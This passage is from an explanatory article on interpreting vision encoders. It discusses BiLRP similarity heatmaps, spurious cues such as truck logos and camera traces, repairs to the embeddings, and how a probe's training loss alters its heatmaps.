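| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing even though CLIP's drop of 4.5 points amounts to only 18 pictures. The researchers added the logo to every picture and changed nothing else, and the errors moved in the direction that BiLRP had suggested. Other trucks labelled as garbage trucks made up 55.1% of CLIP's errors, compared with less than 15% for the other networks.

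The fish result is less clear. SimCLR lost 3.6 points on pictures with people and 3.8 on pictures without them. A probe that uses people as a clue could produce both drops, because the clue would be missing from one group and too common in the other. But the supervised network also did worse on both groups, especially on pictures without people, so the choice of pictures may account for part of the change. Only Barlow Twins did much worse on pictures with people than on pictures without them.

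The errors are better evidence. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified the fish in pictures with people, more than 70% of their wrong predictions were one of the six classes that most often include a person, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

The supervised network was generally steadier than the others, and BiLRP showed it matching images by the trucks and fish in them. This is partly because it had already learned from ImageNet's labels to tell these classes apart. It also had a fault of its own: it matched different parts of trucks, such as the wheels of one with the roof of another. The comparison can't show how steady it would be on a task its labels hadn't covered.

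Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins can often match crops of a picture using only a person in the middle of it, and recognising text and faces helps CLIP match pictures with captions. This explanation fits the examples, but the study doesn't retrain an encoder with only one factor changed, and CLIP differs from the other two in its training pictures as well as its method.

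### Repairing the encoder

A user could deal with the logo by retraining the truck probe on better pictures, but would have to do the same for every other probe that uses CLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues instead changed the encoder itself, by removing the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text.

Removing one feature map raised accuracy on the pictures with logos from 80.5% to 83.8%. Removing five raised it to 85.0%, close to the 85.2% on the original pictures, so the repair eliminated nearly all of the loss. When 20 were removed, accuracy fell to 81.2% on both sets.

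This is good evidence that the text features caused the drop. But the study tested the repair only on the truck task, and it doesn't report whether the repair helps with X-rays or harms tasks that depend on text. An explanation of the embedding can show that the encoder uses text but not whether it should, because that depends on the task. Finding all the trucks that belong to one company, for example, requires an encoder that responds to logos.

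### Systems without a class to explain

Some systems never predict a class. A factory anomaly detector, for example, learns from pictures of products without defects and gives a high score to anything that looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues studied one called D2Neighbors, which measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between a new picture and the nearest training pictures. It has no encoder, but explaining its scores also involves asking what makes two pictures similar.

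Heatmaps of the detector's scores mostly highlighted the defects, but some of the score came from the background. To find out why, the researchers added a step that converts the picture into frequencies and back again. This doesn't change the detector's output, but it let them attribute the score to frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the background's share came from high frequencies, which represent the picture's fine detail.

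They then switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out this grain. D2Neighbors' F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score of PatchCore, a detector that compares patch embeddings from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the researchers blurred all the pictures, including those used for training, the scores on the smoother pictures rose to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore. These figures are averages over only the five product types on which D2Neighbors had initially done well.

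Search engines can rely on equally faint cues. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* and found that many embeddings contain information about the camera and the image file. For CLIP, an average of 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). The figure was 58.3% for MoCo v3 and 54.1% for DINOv2. Chance would be about 50% if the two types were equally common.

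People photograph different things with phones, so subject matter may explain some of this. To reduce its effect, Ramos and colleagues covered the middle 95% of each picture and trained a probe to predict the camera's manufacturer from the embedding of what remained. With CLIP and similar encoders, the probe was right more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

A prediction-level explanation can't explain why someone's search returned so many phone pictures, because the search engine made no prediction. The user could train a probe to identify the camera, but they would first have to suspect that the camera affected the results. A table of matching regions might not help either, because compression leaves traces all over a picture, so the table would probably show weak matches everywhere without identifying their cause. Attributing the similarity to frequencies might be more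 informative, but Kauffmann and colleagues attributed only anomaly scores this way.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these traces. In one experiment, they assigned each ImageNet class its own compression setting, applied it to a chosen share of the class's pictures, and trained a network on the result. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, the network did worse on ordinary test pictures but better on test pictures with the same link. A developer who tested only on pictures prepared like the training set would therefore see an improvement.

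That network was trained with labels. Self-supervised encoders in the DINO family were less sensitive, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to the lack of semantic targets in their training. They were still somewhat sensitive, because two views of the same photograph share its traces and an encoder can use those traces to match the views.

A linear layer added after the encoder can repair the embeddings. It is trained to make compression settings hard to predict while keeping the embeddings close to the originals. In tests, the layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same or rose slightly. On unusual pictures, such as sketches, it often helped the most sensitive encoders but sometimes hurt DINOv2.

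### One encoder, different heatmaps

Another problem with explaining a probe's prediction is that the heatmap depends on how the probe was trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze a range of encoders and changed only the probe's loss. They compared the ordinary softmax loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

The heatmaps were compared on grids of pictures from different classes, with one class explained at a time. The score is the share of the heatmap's positive values that falls on the picture of that class. In a 2 by 2 grid, an evenly spread heatmap would score 25%. The table shows scores in percent for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on ordinary networks and for B-cos networks, whose design provides its own heatmaps.

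| Encoder | LRP, softmax | LRP, yes-or-no | B-cos, softmax | B-cos, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | not given | not given |
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 | 48 | 81 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 43 | 71 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 43 | 80 |

The choice of loss can affect a probe's heatmaps while having little effect on its accuracy. With a vision transformer trained by DINO, the probes trained with the two losses were 77.2% and 77.6% accurate, but the yes-or-no loss gave better heatmaps under all three explanation methods tested on that network. However, Grad-CAM and gradients multiplied by the input improved consistently only for B-cos networks.

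Gairola and colleagues suggest that the softmax loss causes the problem because it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every class's score. In the three-number example, subtracting (0, 1, 0) from both of the probe's weight vectors gives (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (−1, 0, 0) for "cat". The probabilities stay the same for every input. But for the embedding (1, 3, 5), snow contributes 3 of the first probe's "dog" score of 4, and nothing to the second probe's score of 1. When the researchers built two equivalent probes like this for a real encoder, the heatmaps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

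Explaining the difference between the "dog" and "cat" scores, instead of the raw score, removes this disagreement, at least for methods such as integrated gradients that treat the probe's score as a weighted sum. The difference is 2 for both probes and comes entirely from the first number, so both get the same heatmap. With more classes, explaining the score minus the average of all the scores has the same effect. The raw score was a poor thing to explain because softmax training leaves part of it undetermined. This won't always make softmax and yes-or-no probes agree, since they may have learned to use different directions.

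The probe's depth also matters. Gairola and colleagues replaced linear probes with three-layer B-cos probes and drew heatmaps with integrated gradients. The score rose from 70% to 89% for DINO and from 69% to 83% for MoCo v2, and DINO's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, ordinary multi-layer probes made the heatmaps less precise.

Since the encoders didn't change, all these differences must come from the probes. A heatmap of a prediction describes the encoder and the probe together, so a user can't attribute the heatmap's faults to the encoder without trying other probes. If DINO's heatmap covers the wrong picture when the probe is trained with one loss and the right picture when it is trained with another, DINO's embedding contained the information needed for both. Explaining the similarity between two embeddings avoids this source of variation because it involves no probe.

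Gairola and colleagues go further and conclude that the probe's training matters much more than the encoder's. Their B-cos results support this, because changing the probe's loss adds 28 to 37 points, while the encoders differ by at most 10 points under either loss. Their LRP results don't support it, because changing the loss adds 18 to 40 points, while the encoders differ by 33 points under one loss and 41 under the other. As with other localisation tests, a higher score doesn't prove that a heatmap is more faithful.

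### When is the prediction the right thing to explain?

Suppose a clinic uses one encoder and one fixed probe to detect one disease. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis wants to know what led to it. A linear probe with two classes uses a single direction in the encoder's 2,048-dimensional representation, so the 2,047 directions orthogonal to it can't have affected the result.

An explanation of the embedding would include features that the probe ignores. For the embedding (1, 3, 5), where the third component represents brightness, Crabbé and van der Schaar's wrapper explains the squared length, which is 1 + 9 + 25 = 35. Brightness accounts for 25 of this, so the heatmap would mostly show what makes the picture bright. But the probe gives brightness no weight when classifying the picture as "dog" or "cat", so someone who used this heatmap to explain the classification would attribute it to the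 wrong part of the picture.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction between encoding a cue and relying on it. Even if a probe can predict the scanner or hospital from an embedding, a diagnosis based on the same embedding may not use that information.

The COVID classifier shows how the two can come apart. It is a support vector machine (SVM), and one can write its score as a weighted sum of similarities to the training pictures $x_i$:

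$$s(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,f(x)\cdot f(x_i)+\theta$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive for COVID pictures and negative for the rest, and in a standard SVM they add up to zero. If the text on an X-ray raised its similarity to every training picture by 5, the increases would cancel and the diagnosis would stay the same. The text can affect the diagnosis only if it raises some similarities more than others. BiLRP can show that two X-rays match because of their text, but we need the classifier's weights to determine whether this changes the diagnosis.

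If an encoder's embeddings contain a cue, that is still a good reason to check whether a downstream prediction relies on it. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 encoders for microscope images of tissue and found that all of them were sensitive to technical differences between medical centres. According to BIFOLD's report on the version published in June 2026, probes could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it had learned to associate the sample's hospital with healthy tissue. Repairs to the embeddings reduced such errors considerably but didn't eliminate them.

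The right level to explain therefore depends on which parts of the system are already fixed. For a single decision by a finished classifier, the doctor should explain the difference between the scores of the competing diagnoses. A developer who releases an encoder for others to use can't do this because the classifiers don't exist yet, and explaining one trial probe would cover only the directions that probe uses. For a search engine, the similarity score is the output, so there is no downstream prediction to explain.

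A developer can also use an explanation at one level to choose a test at the other. With the trucks, BiLRP suggested that CLIP relied on logos, and adding a logo to every picture confirmed that the probe did too. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* recommends the same kind of test for medical images, changing the suspected cue but not the clinical content and checking whether the predictions change. For the COVID classifier, this would mean erasing the text from the X-rays and classifying them again. Kauffmann and colleagues don't report doing this, so the text is a likely but unproven cause of the ten false alarms.
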